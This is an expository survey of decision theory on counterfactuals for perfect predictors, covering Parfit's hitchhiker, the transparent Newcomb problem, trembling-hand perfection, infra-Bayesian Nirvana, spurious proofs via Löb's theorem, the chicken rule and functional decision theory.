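The definition by inputs changes the question but not the scenario. Theorists have also tried changing the scenario instead, so that an agent who never pays can be in town, or a two-boxer can face a full box, without contradiction. The simplest change is to let the predictor make mistakes.

### A driver who makes mistakes

In *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, Leong considers a driver who draws a random number from 1 to 10,000 before deciding whether to take a hitchhiker to town. If she draws a 1, she takes him whether or not he would pay her. Otherwise, she predicts perfectly whether he would pay, and takes him only if he would. Suppose she draws 120 and leaves him in the desert because he would never pay. We can now ask what he would have done in town, because he would have been there if she had drawn a 1.

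With Leong's utilities, the average result for a never-payer is

$$\tfrac{1}{10{,}000}(0) + \tfrac{9{,}999}{10{,}000}(-1{,}000{,}000) = -999{,}900.$$

A hitchhiker who always pays still gets −50. One who never pays gets close to −1,000,000, the result the original story was meant to give him, and here that result follows from the rules. Never paying would be the better policy only if the driver took more than 99.995% of the hitchhikers who never pay.

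The change makes it harder to defend the view that the hitchhiker should pay. With a perfect driver, no never-payer reaches town. Now one in 10,000 does and keeps his money, so a critic can point to somebody who did better by not paying.

Leong's own objection is that an agent may reasonably treat a perfect predictor differently from an almost perfect one. For example, a hitchhiker might pay only perfect drivers. The rules of the story are part of his input, so he can tell which kind of driver he has met. He doesn't pay if her error rate is one in 10,000 or even one in a billion, so his responses to ever smaller error rates don't show what he would do if the rate were exactly zero. A perfect driver who used a version of the story with errors to decide about him would leave him behind, although he would have paid her.

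*Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Erkenntnis*, argues that it is irrational to think a predictor's infallibility makes a difference, and that people think so because of a well-documented cognitive illusion. If this is right, the noisy story gives the correct answer for rational agents. But the driver also has to predict irrational agents, and a hitchhiker who pays only drivers who predict perfectly still has a well-defined program.

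One could instead let the driver make mistakes while the hitchhiker's input still describes her as perfect. He then responds to the same input as in the original story, so the answer is correct. But Leong's definition already gives this answer without the change, and the driver's mistakes only make it possible for him to receive the input.

### Moves that a strategy rules out

Game theorists have long worked with a similar problem. In a game with several moves, a player's strategy specifies what he does at every point where it is his turn, including points that his own earlier moves prevent the game from reaching. If he plans to end the game on his first move, his strategy must still include what he would do on his third, though a plan of action wouldn't need that entry. The economist Ariel Rubinstein, in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* (1991), suggested interpreting the extra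 entries as the other players' beliefs about what he would do. The never-payer's entry for the town has a similar use, since only the driver consults it.

Reinhard Selten, another economist, made these entries matter in a 1975 paper on equilibrium in such games. He supposed that players have a small chance of making any available move by mistake, so play can reach every point. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Selten called an equilibrium perfect if it is the limit of equilibria in games with these mistakes, as the chance of a mistake shrinks to zero. The idea is now known as the "trembling hand".

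Selten's method can give the opposite verdict from a calculation with a predictor. Suppose the researcher cannot predict the trading program. She first decides whether to release her virus. If she does, the program either wires her $100 million or refuses, and refusing costs each of them $150 million. It is an equilibrium for her not to release the virus and for the program to refuse if she did, since releasing it would lose her $150 million and the program never has to carry out its refusal. Now suppose she releases the virus by mistake with a small probability ε. Refusing costs the program 150ε million dollars on average and paying costs it 100ε million, so the program should pay, and the equilibrium isn't perfect.

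If the researcher predicts the program well, refusing is still the better policy with the same small error, because a program that pays receives the demand every time and not just by mistake. In stories about predictors, the agent's policy affects which situations arise, even when mistakes are possible, whereas a player's strategy in Selten's games has no influence on how often the other players make mistakes or what they intend.

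### Which mistakes?

In Leong's version, the driver makes an error once in 10,000 times, but the error could also be the hitchhiker's. Suppose instead that the driver predicts perfectly, and that the hitchhiker intends never to pay but once in 10,000 times hands over the money because his hand slips. The driver foresees the slips, so she gives him a ride on exactly those occasions.

In both versions, a man who intends never to pay can end up in town. He keeps his money there if the errors are the driver's, but if the errors are his own, he always pays, because he gets to town only when he is about to pay by mistake. This difference remains however rare the errors are.

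The hitchhiker who pays only in daylight raises the same difficulty. He pays after every mistaken lift if the driver's mistakes all happen by day, and after none if they all happen after dark. Selten's definition allows for this dependence, since an equilibrium only has to survive one way of making the mistakes vanish. For a predictor, though, somebody has to choose the errors, because the original story has none and so nothing in it determines what they would be.

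### Forgetting that the box is full

In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Leong instead keeps the predictor perfect and removes part of what the agent knows. He first distinguishes two kinds of alternative to the actual world. A "decision counterfactual" keeps the past fixed and changes only the choice, so a person who has been a defector all along magically cooperates at the last moment. A "raw counterfactual" is a world that is consistent from beginning to end, in which the person was a cooperator all along.

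Altering only the agent's choice is easier than working out a different past for every choice, and it usually gives the same answer. Newcomb's problem is an exception, because a different past for the agent means a different prediction and different contents for box B. Leong therefore compares raw counterfactuals, in which the past differs as well as the choice. In one world the agent is a one-boxer and receives $1,000,000, and in the other the agent is a two-boxer and receives $1,000.

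In the transparent version, an agent who sees a full box and knows that the predictor is perfect has only one raw counterfactual left, the world in which he takes B alone. There is nothing to compare it with. Leong's remedy is to erase the information about what the agent will do, and this means erasing the sight of the full box as well, since it implies the choice. Two worlds then remain:

- The box is full, and the agent takes B alone and receives $1,000,000.
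- The box is empty, and the agent takes both and receives $1,000.

Taking B alone is better. The hitchhiker's case works the same way. If we drop the stipulation that he is in town, we can compare a payer, who ends up in town with −50, with a never-payer, who ends up in the desert with −1,000,000. In both cases, this shifts the question from the agent who sees the million or the town to how each kind of agent ends up, whatever it sees.

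Erasing too much causes a different problem. In one of Leong's examples, an agent who takes only box B later chooses between $1,000 and $2,000, and an agent who takes both boxes later chooses between nothing and $10 million. If we erase everything about how the agent decides, one-boxers end up with either $1,001,000 or $1,002,000, and two-boxers with either $1,000 or $10,001,000, so neither one-boxing nor two-boxing has a single value. Leong prefers to compare policies that cover all three decisions, and the best of these is to take both boxes and then the $10 million.

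Leong admits that the method also depends on the definition by inputs, because erasure does not specify what the predictor expects a two-boxer to do in front of a full box. He adds that once we have erased enough, a table of inputs and outputs contains everything relevant about the agent, so the two techniques complement each other.

### What should the agent forget?

A commenter on the post objected that forgetting has "so many free parameters" that it hardly simplifies the problem. The commenter argued that knowing exactly what to erase would be as good as knowing which counterfactuals to use, and that nobody has a general method for determining either. Leong replied that ethical theories such as deontology also leave much open, and that he had only begun to develop the idea. He would be pleased even if theorists had to work out each case by hand, since that might explain their current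 intuitions.

They also disagreed about who does the forgetting. Leong takes the position of an outside observer judging whether an agent chose well, while the commenter wanted a theory that the agent itself could use. A theorist can describe a decision problem with the agent left out, but an agent in that problem faces a complete world and may be able to predict its own choice. That prediction might come from the agent's reasoning rather than from anything it observes, so the commenter thought the notion of an input was problematic too.

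The commenter preferred to let the agent consider actions that contradict what it knows. In his example, a perfect predictor cooks you a dinner chosen from the dishes it predicts you will eat. If you don't like pudding, you should be someone who refuses it, even though anyone served pudding can be sure he will eat it. The commenter held that such a diner literally would not eat the pudding. For Leong, we are rating the diner on whether the predictor can serve him pudding at all, rather than on what he does with a pudding he never gets.

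By the end of 2019, Leong also had doubts. In *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, he wrote that making the agent forget the full box had always felt shaky, and he proposed weakening the assumption instead of deleting it. "The agent sees a full box" becomes "the agent sees a full box, or the predictor simulates the agent seeing one". This leaves three consistent outcomes. Either the box is full and the agent takes B alone, or the box is empty and the agent takes B alone or both. The earlier list had omitted the agent who finds an empty box and takes only that box, which the rules allow because the prediction concerns only how the agent responds to a full box.

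In practice the two changes are nearly equivalent, since we already knew that the predictor was modelling the agent. Leong thought the weaker assumption made it easier to argue that the problem was still the same. But he called this a matter of social convention, which mathematics cannot settle.

A commenter had written a small Haskell program to show that two-boxing is consistent, and challenged Leong to say which part of it was wrong. Leong did not dispute the program. He said that a valid proof can still start from a false premise, so someone has to show that the program represents the problem as people state it. The commenter then agreed that the two of them had no quarrel, because Leong was trying to justify an approach that people already used.

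### Unlimited reward for a wrong prediction

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents that cannot describe their world completely, deals with contradictions differently. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy gave the example of agents that reason about themselves, since no agent can have a perfect model of itself. An infra-Bayesian agent considers a set of possible environments rather than one complete description, and judges each policy by its result in the worst of them. One can picture an adversary, whom Kosoy and Appel call Murphy, choosing the environment after seeing the policy.

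The 2020 post *Belief functions and decision theory* explains how to fit predictors into this scheme. For every policy the agent might have, there is an environment in which the predictor has predicted it. If the agent acts against the prediction, the history ends in an observation called Nirvana, which is worth infinite reward. Murphy wants the agent to do badly, so he avoids any environment in which Nirvana has a positive probability.

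In the original Newcomb problem, this leaves only correct predictions. A one-boxer gets $1,000,000 if Murphy chooses the prediction "one-box" and infinite reward if he chooses "two-box", so the worst case is $1,000,000. A two-boxer's worst case is $1,000. The agent therefore takes one box, and nobody has to decide what a one-boxer would do after a prediction of "two-box".

The method also handles a perfect blackmailer correctly. If she predicts that the trading program will pay, she releases the virus, and a program that refuses proves her wrong and reaches Nirvana. If she predicts that it will refuse, she does nothing. In the worst case, therefore, refusing loses nothing, while paying loses $100 million.

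### When the full box never appears

The transparent Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor can lead to a contradiction. In the table, f₁ always takes B alone, f₂ takes B alone if B is full and both boxes if B is empty, f₃ does the reverse of f₂, and f₄ always takes both.

| Agent's policy | Prediction f₁ or f₂ (B full) | Prediction f₃ (B empty) | Prediction f₄ (B empty) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
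| f₁ | $1,000,000 | $0 | ∞ | $0 |
| f₂ | $1,000,000 | ∞ | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| f₃ | ∞ | $0 | ∞ | $0 |
| f₄ | ∞ | ∞ | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The best policies are f₂ and f₄, which tie at $1,000, although an agent with policy f₂ ought to receive the million. Murphy can choose the false prediction f₄ for this agent and leave B empty. The agent then takes both boxes, as predicted. It would have taken only B if B had been full, but it never sees a full box, so its actions never contradict the prediction.

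The same failure occurs in Parfit's hitchhiker. If Murphy chooses the prediction "Don't Pay", the driver leaves the hitchhiker in the desert even if he would have paid, and the hitchhiker has no chance to show it. The worst case is therefore −1,000,000 whether or not the hitchhiker would pay.

The post calls the missing condition pseudocausality. Let Θ(π) be the set of probability distributions over histories that are allowed for policy π, leaving out those that give Nirvana any probability. Pseudocausality requires that if m belongs to Θ(π), and policy π′ is compatible with every history that has positive probability under m, then m also belongs to Θ(π′). In the transparent problem, Θ(f₄) contains the distribution in which B is certainly empty and the agent takes both. An agent with policy f₂ would act the same way in that history, so Θ(f₂) would have to contain this distribution too. It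 doesn't, because a perfect predictor never gives such an agent an empty box, so the condition fails.

This explains the difference between the hitchhiker and the blackmailer. An agent who refuses blackmail accepts a worse result in a bad situation to make that situation impossible. If the blackmailer wrongly predicts that the agent will pay, she sends the demand, and the agent can prove her wrong by refusing. A hitchhiker who pays accepts a worse result in a good situation to make that situation possible. If the driver wrongly predicts that he won't pay, he never reaches that situation and can't prove the driver wrong. According to the post, perfect predictors cause a problem only in cases like the hitchhiker's.

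Small errors would fix this. If the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake, an agent with policy f₂ whom Murphy has labelled f₄ has some chance of seeing a full box, taking B alone and reaching Nirvana. Nirvana's reward is infinite, so any chance of reaching it makes the expected reward infinite, and Murphy has to predict f₂ correctly to prevent this. If the predictor also leaves the box empty by mistake 1% of the time, f₂ is worth $990,010, as it is under UDT. The post also considers errors by the agent, in which a coin occasionally makes it do the opposite of what it intends. The predictor knows how the coin will land, and the agent reaches Nirvana if its intention, rather than its act, differs from the prediction.

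The post's other solution keeps the predictor perfect and labels every history that ends in Nirvana as possible or impossible. A history with probability zero can still count as possible, in which case the post treats its probability as infinitely small but not zero. Murphy avoids these histories as well. The label is needed because the value of the false prediction stays infinite as the predictor's error rate falls, but drops to $1,000 when the error rate is exactly zero.

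One might object that the device is a roundabout way of excluding unwanted cases. The post acknowledges that some readers will find Nirvana "an ugly hack", and it proves that they can do without it by listing the allowed outcomes for each policy directly. For a single problem of this kind, the agent then chooses exactly as UDT does. But whoever writes the list has to know that an agent with policy f₂ gets a full box, which depends on how the agent responds to the input "full". The predictions in the original version are also whole policies, which include a response to "full" even if the agent never sees it. The device can therefore keep contradictory branches out of the calculation, but it still relies on the definition by inputs to specify what the predictor was predicting.

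### Contradictions as lost probability

A more recent post, *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, replaces the infinite reward with missing probability. Probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability of a logical contradiction. When the agent acts against the prediction, that branch ends and its probability disappears. Outcomes are scored as losses between 0 and 1, and the agent judges a policy by the largest expected loss that Murphy can arrange. A vanished branch adds nothing to the loss, so Murphy gains nothing from it.

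The post applies this to a variant of the scandal problem. A house has a 1% chance of having termites, which would cost its owner $1 million. A blackmailer knows whether the house has termites and can predict whether the owner would pay him. He sends a letter demanding $1,000 if the house has no termites and the owner would pay, or if it has termites and the owner would refuse. Losses are measured in millions of dollars, so termites count as a loss of 1 and paying the blackmailer as a loss of 0.001.

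Suppose that the owner would refuse, but Murphy chooses the false prediction that he will pay. In 99% of cases the letter arrives, the owner refuses, and the branch disappears. In the other 1% there are termites and no letter, for an expected loss of 0.01. The correct prediction also gives 0.01, so this is his worst case. For an owner who pays, the correct prediction gives

$$0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.01099,$$

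and the false one gives no loss at all. Refusing is better, as it was when UDT compared the two policies.

The post restates pseudocausality as a condition on optimal policies. There must be an optimal policy A such that any other policy B is also optimal if everything that can happen under B is compatible with A. It gives a theorem that when this condition holds, an agent that faces the problem repeatedly can do as well in the long run as the best policy for the original problem.

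The condition does hold for one version of the transparent problem, in which the predictor leaves B empty if and only if she expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing it empty. The best policy in this version is f₃, which takes both boxes when B is full and only B when it is empty, and earns $1,001,000. If Murphy wrongly predicts that this agent will take both boxes on seeing B empty, the agent sees B empty and takes only B, which contradicts his prediction. Under the usual rule, where the prediction is about what the agent does on seeing B full, the condition fails and the method again cannot distinguish f₂ from f₄.

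Here, small errors help only if the agent faces the problem more than once. Let ε be the chance that the predictor fills the box for an agent who would take both boxes. The loss scale counts $1,001,000 as zero and $1,000 as about 0.999. Over a single round, f₂ and f₄ both have a worst-case loss of 0.999(1 − ε). If the box is full by mistake, an agent following f₄ collects $1,001,000 and has no loss. An agent following f₂ contradicts the false prediction, so that branch disappears and also adds no loss.

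Over several rounds, one contradiction makes the whole history disappear. If Murphy predicts f₄ in all n rounds for an agent with policy f₂, the average loss per round is

$$0.999(1 - \varepsilon)^n.$$

With ε at 1%, this is about 0.37 after a hundred rounds, while an agent that really has policy f₄ still loses about 0.99 per round. As the number of rounds grows, Murphy has to predict f₂ correctly in most of them, and the agent's average winnings approach $1,000,000.

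If ε is zero, the expression stays at 0.999 for every n, so repetition makes no difference. The agent learns to expect an empty box whatever its policy, and it has no reason to prefer one response to a full box over the other.

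## Proving what would follow from an action not taken

Wei Dai left open how his updateless agent's mathematical intuition works out what would follow from each possible output. Formal proof is one precise way to do this. The agent has its own source code and the world's, and tries to prove what payoff each action would yield. But a deterministic program takes only one action, so an agent reasoning about any other action must suppose something that contradicts its own code. The contradiction that troubled the driver can therefore arise in the agent's own deliberation, even when there is no predictor.

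### An agent that searches for proofs

Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, described such an agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. The world is a program U that calls the agent A as a subroutine and returns a payoff. The agent can read both programs, so it is uncertain about nothing except what it has not yet worked out. It searches all formal proofs up to a fixed length for theorems of the form

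$$A() = a \;\rightarrow\; U() = u,$$

meaning "if the agent does a, the payoff is u". It then takes the action with the highest proved payoff. In Newcomb's problem, the program U calls A twice, once to fill box B and once to pay out. It follows from the code of U that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000, so nobody has to tell the agent that one of the calls is a prediction.

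The arrow is the if-then of classical logic, which is true whenever its "if" part is false. For an agent that one-boxes, "if the agent two-boxes, the payoff is zero" is true, and so is "if the agent two-boxes, the payoff is a billion." Slepnev's example is that a different choice would have made Santa appear. Such sentences are often provable, because one can prove which action the agent takes by tracing its program.

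Some valid proofs about what would follow from an action hold only because the agent does not take that action. These proofs do no harm if the agent finds them only after it has chosen. A proof of this kind that misleads the agent's choice is called a spurious proof.

### Five dollars or ten

In the standard example, the 5-and-10 problem, an agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. In *Embedded Agency*'s version, a program U returns the payoff, 5 or 10, depending on which bill the agent takes. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof that taking $5 yields x and taking $10 yields y, where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10.

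If the search is long enough, the agent always takes $5, although one would expect it to find no such proof and take $10. This follows from Löb's theorem (1955), which applies to formal systems that can do arithmetic and can therefore express claims about their own proofs. By the theorem, if such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S. This is surprising because that statement seems to mean only that the system is reliable about S, yet the system can prove it only for sentences that it can prove anyway.

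The theorem has a short proof, which uses a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then S is true". Suppose L is provable. Then the system can also prove that L is provable, since checking a proof is mechanical. From these two facts it can prove S. So if L is provable, S is provable, and the system can carry out this reasoning itself. By assumption, the system also proves that if S is provable, S is true. It can therefore prove that if L is provable, S is true. This is L, so the system has proved L, and S follows.

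Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes $5, the payoff is 5, and if the agent takes $10, the payoff is 0".

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. The agent's search then finds a proof with x = 5 and y = 0, so the agent takes $5.
3. The payoff is 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take $10, so the second half of P is also true, because its "if" part is false.
5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.
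6. This reasoning uses only the code of A and U, so the system can prove line 5.
7. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
8. The agent finds a proof of P and takes $5.

Every step is valid, and P is true. The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved that taking it yields nothing, but that claim is true only because the agent rejects the $10. Further thought doesn't correct the error, and the agent never finds out what the $10 is worth because it never takes it.

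An agent that reasons with probabilities has a related problem. If it is certain it won't take the $10, it gives that action probability zero, so calculating the expected payoff given that action means dividing zero by zero.

### Which proof comes first

*Embedded Agency* admits to having "slightly cheated", because its agent takes $5 if it finds a proof and $10 by default. If the agent instead acts on whatever it proves first about each action, the result depends on the order in which it searches for proofs.

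According to Slepnev, Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev constructs a case where the proof comes from a separate program, Q. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. The agent checks Q's proof and, if it is valid and shows that some action is best, takes that action. Q searches for a proof of the sentence X, "action 1 yields 5, and any other action yields at most 5". If Q finds one, the agent takes action 1, and X is true because the agent takes no other action. By Löb's theorem X is provable, so Q finds a proof and the agent gets 5.

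Q is malicious by design, but Slepnev warns that the same thing can happen by accident. Suppose U performs a long calculation before paying 10. A genuine proof that the other action is better has to include the calculation, while the spurious proof can leave it out. An agent that starts with actions likely to have short proofs may then find the spurious proof first. If the long calculation ends in a payoff of 0 instead, the agent may choose correctly because of a spurious proof.

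In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) works out exactly how the search order matters for one class of agents. These agents have a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell them whether a given sentence has a proof of any length. They use it to check for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one for which PA proves the if-then sentence. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff.

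The agent always records either an action's true payoff or the first payoff on its list. Benson-Tilsen assumes a world simple enough for PA to prove the true payoff. If PA also proves a different payoff for the same action, the two results imply that the agent does not take that action. PA can then prove every payoff for it, so the agent records the first one on its list.

Benson-Tilsen's theorem gives the following choices for the two bills when the possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10 and ties go to the $10 bill.

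| First payoff checked for the $5 bill | 0 checked first for the $10 bill | 5 checked first for the $10 bill | 10 checked first for the $10 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | takes $10 | takes $10 | takes $10 |
| 5 | takes $5 | takes $10 | takes $10 |
| 10 | takes $5 | takes $10 | takes $10 |

Suppose the agent checks 5 first for the $5 bill and 0 first for the $10 bill. If PA proves that the agent won't take $10, the agent records 0 for that bill and 5 for the other, so it takes $5. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if it is provable that the agent won't take $10, the agent won't take $10". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that the agent won't take $10.

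The right-hand column is safe, but a designer who doesn't know which bill is worth more has to check the highest payoff first for both bills. Benson-Tilsen proves that this is the only search order that guarantees the best result when the designer knows just the available actions and possible payoffs.

### Playing chicken with the universe

The usual guard against spurious proofs is a rule that Nesov worked out in 2011. In Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), the agent follows three steps.

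1. If the proof system proves that the agent will not do a, for some action a, do a immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff that the system proves would follow.
3. Take the action with the highest of these payoffs.

Slepnev calls the first step playing chicken with the universe, after the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If the system proves that the agent will not take the $10, the agent takes it, and the system has proved something false. A sound system proves only truths, so it cannot prove this. It also cannot prove that the agent will take the $5, since that would imply that the agent won't take the $10. The same argument applies with the bills exchanged, so a sound system cannot prove in advance which bill the agent takes.

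Slepnev first wrote that such a proof would make the system inconsistent, then changed this to "unsound" after a reader's correction. Consistency is enough to keep the agent from finding such a proof if the agent has no oracle and only searches proofs up to some fixed length. The agent's run is then finite, so the system can prove, step by step, that the agent takes the $10, contradicting the earlier proof that it doesn't. Tracing the run always yields a proof of what the agent does, but if the system is consistent, that proof is too long for the agent to find before it acts.

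The guard blocks line 2 of the argument for taking the $5. If P were provable, the system would prove that taking the $10 yields 0. It can also prove from the code of U that taking the $10 yields 10. It would therefore prove that the agent doesn't take the $10, and this proof would make the guarded agent take the $10 in its first step. The system can no longer show that P would be true if it were provable, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

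Slepnev uses the same reasoning for Newcomb's problem. The system can prove from U's code that one-boxing yields $1,000,000. If it also proved that one-boxing yields $42, it could prove that the agent does not one-box, and the agent would then immediately one-box. A sound system therefore proves only the correct payoffs, and the agent takes one box.

Benson-Tilsen finds the guard unsatisfactory because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the guard. The guard also does not carry over easily to an agent that reasons with probabilities. The obvious version is to take any action that has probability zero, but this may only ensure that the action's probability is infinitely small but not zero.

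### What makes a proof spurious

The guard stops the agent from acting on spurious proofs but leaves "spurious" undefined. Slepnev considered this the larger problem, because nobody could say exactly what separates a "silly" conditional from a "serious" one.

A reader of Slepnev's post suggested comparing proof lengths. A conditional would count as silly if the system could prove its "if" part false, or its "then" part true, with a shorter proof than the conditional itself requires. Slepnev replied that he could defeat such a test by adjusting the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.

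*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a case that doesn't depend on such adjustments. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and action 2 pays 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that doing so yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Since mathematicians are confident that PA is consistent, action 1 seems to be worth 10.

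PA proves instead that action 1 yields 0. Suppose, within PA, that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10. It got 10, so PA is consistent. It took action 1, so PA proves that action 1 yields 10. PA also proves that this proof exists, and hence that the agent takes action 1. PA would then prove that the payoff is 10, and therefore that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so the supposition is contradictory. Therefore, if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0.

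The agent therefore settles for 5. Yet PA cannot prove that the agent avoids action 1. If it could, it could also prove by explosion that action 1 yields 10, and the agent would take it. So no proof of any length shows that the "if" part is false, and the chicken rule is never triggered. The post argues that we should trust the intuition that a payoff of 0 is not a real consequence of action 1. If so, a conditional can mislead the agent without being spurious in the usual sense. Benson-Tilsen's result does not cover this case because it assumes that PA can prove the true payoff of every action.

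### An agent told that the box is full

Leong ends *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* by noting that Slepnev had discussed the problem many years earlier and pointed out that an inconsistent situation can lead to spurious counterfactuals. The transparent Newcomb problem shows how this can happen.

Suppose a proof-searching agent sees that box B is full and adds "B is full" to its axioms. It already knows the usual rule for filling B and that the predictor is perfect. It can now prove two things about taking both boxes:

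- The payoff is $1,001,000, because B is full.
- The payoff is $1,000, because the predictor would have left B empty.

These are incompatible, so the agent can prove that it does not take both boxes, and from that it can prove any payoff for taking both. If it has no guard against this, its choice depends on which proof it finds first. If it first proves that taking both yields nothing, it takes only B, so the predictor has filled B and the axiom was true. If it first proves that taking both yields $1,001,000, it takes both, so the predictor has left B empty and the axiom was false. In *If proofs of one-boxing and two-boxing are both valid*, a LessWrong discussion that touches on the transparent problem, one participant said the outcome for proof-searching agents depends on the agent's details, and called this "the same old spurious proof problem".

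The chicken rule makes the outcome worse here, because the agent takes both boxes as soon as it proves that it won't, and so loses the million. The rule is harmless only if the proof system is sound, but this system has "B is full" as an axiom. The axiom is false whenever the predictor is working out the response of an agent who would take both.

The agent avoids this if it uses the observation only to look up its response, as in UDT, and doesn't add the observation to its axioms. It can then prove each policy's payoff from the world program without contradiction. Leong's method of erasing the sight of the full box also removes the false axiom. Arbital instead stipulates that the predictor might conceivably be wrong, since an agent facing a full box would otherwise have to condition on "a visible impossibility".

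### Soares and Fallenstein's two attempts

In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein look for a procedure that takes a description of any problem and identifies the best available action. One of their attempts uses proof search, going through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through the actions and returns the first one that PA proves would lead to that outcome.

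A prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs illustrates the procedure. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its opponent gets 0. No action provably leads to 3, because the programs always act alike. The next-best outcome is 2, and PA proves that cooperating leads to it, so the procedure returns "cooperate".

The procedure needs a halting oracle, which Soares and Fallenstein accept because they want a definition of the best action, not a practical algorithm. A more serious limit is that the procedure can find an action only if a proof about that action's outcome exists. There may be no such proof if the environment is random, or if other agents are searching for proofs about what the procedure will recommend.

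The procedure can also fail in a simple case. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1, and we ask what would have been best for a program that always returns Low. PA proves that this program never returns Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, it gets 3. If the procedure considers Med before High, it names Med as the best action.

This is a problem when judging a hitchhiker who never pays. PA can prove that his program doesn't pay, so it can also prove that paying leads to any given outcome, including death in the desert.

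The procedure does work when an agent uses it to choose its own action. Suppose PA proves that the agent won't take some action a. PA then proves that a leads to the best outcome on the list. The procedure must therefore return either a, which would contradict PA's proof, or another action that PA has proved leads to the best outcome. In the second case, the agent gets the best outcome, so the spurious proof about a does no harm. If PA doesn't prove of any action that the agent won't take it, every conditional that the procedure finds is genuine. Still, Soares and Fallenstein are troubled that the procedure fails on other programs, and they doubt that logical implication is the right way to understand counterpossibles.

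Their other attempt starts from causal decision theory's diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. To evaluate an action, the theorist cuts the arrows leading into it, sets the action by hand and follows the effects. In the prisoner's dilemma, this changes one program's action but not the other's. If the opponent cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so the agent defects. Soares and Fallenstein consider adding a node for the algorithm that both programs run, with arrows to both actions. Setting this node to "cooperate" makes both programs cooperate and yields 2, while setting it to "defect" yields 1.

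One obstacle is drawing the diagram, because somebody has to recognise the algorithm in the physical world, perhaps in an opponent written in another programming language. An opponent that copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise is harder still, because its behaviour depends on both the algorithm and a source of randomness.

The other obstacle is working out what else changes when the node changes. The copying opponent clearly does, but it is unclear what happens to algorithms that merely correlate with the agent's, or to agents that act on an imperfect model of it. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic a deterministic algorithm would break by returning something other than its actual output, and how this would affect other logical statements. They are unsure whether these questions are meaningful.

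## Supposing that a function had a different output

Soares and Fallenstein ask about an output that an algorithm does not have. The driver's question is easier, because the driver only needs to know what the hitchhiker's decision algorithm, d, returns in town. Suppose that d returns "Pay" for even numbers and "Don't Pay" for odd ones. In Leong's construction, the number 2 represents the town, so d(2) = Pay.

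Suppose the hitchhiker who runs d is deciding whether to pay. To compare his options, he wants to know what would happen if d(2) were "Pay" and what would happen if it were "Don't Pay". In fact d(2) is "Pay", and it could not have been anything else. For it to be "Don't Pay", either 2 would have to be odd or d would have to be a different function.

We can ask for a function's value without supposing anything false, even if the input never occurs, but to ask what would follow if the value were different, we have to suppose a mathematical falsehood. The driver can use Leong's definition to work out which output to predict, but the hitchhiker can't use it to work out what else would be true if that output were different.

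An agent that deliberates well cannot avoid such suppositions. According to a commenter on Schwarz's post, Soares has claimed that the whole point of writing an algorithm that compares acts and returns the best one is to make it contradictory for the algorithm to return a worse one. If so, an agent that chooses well always considers outputs that its own algorithm rules out.

### The rule that functional decision theory uses

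An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) chooses as if setting the output of its decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares would like to write this rule with an operator called "true", which takes a mathematical sentence and adjusts the agent's probabilities to show how things would be if the sentence were true. For example, an agent could use it to ask how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They admit that it is not clear how to define this operator, so they give the agent a graph instead:

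$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=\operatorname*{argmax}_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x})=a)\big).$$

Here P is the agent's probabilities, G is the graph, x is what the agent has observed, and V is the payoff. The rule picks the act a with the highest expected payoff. The expression with underlined letters names a variable in the graph that stands for the output of FDT on these same inputs. The "do" operator, from Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets this variable to a and recomputes only the variables downstream of it.

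The rule refers to itself, because the graph contains a variable for the output of a calculation that uses the graph. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this harmless. The agent needs the variable but does not need to know its value, and a theorem by Stephen Kleene shows how to build data structures that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

Under causal decision theory, the agent sets a variable for its physical act and updates on what it has observed, whereas under FDT it sets a variable for a mathematical fact, and its observations determine which variable it sets. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, Fiona faces the transparent Newcomb problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. She sees that box B is full, so she sets the variable for FDT's output on the input "full". In the scenario she considers, box B is probably full if she sets the variable to "take B alone" and probably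 empty if she sets it to "take both", even though she can see the million. Her expected payoffs are the same as under updateless decision theory, so she takes B alone.

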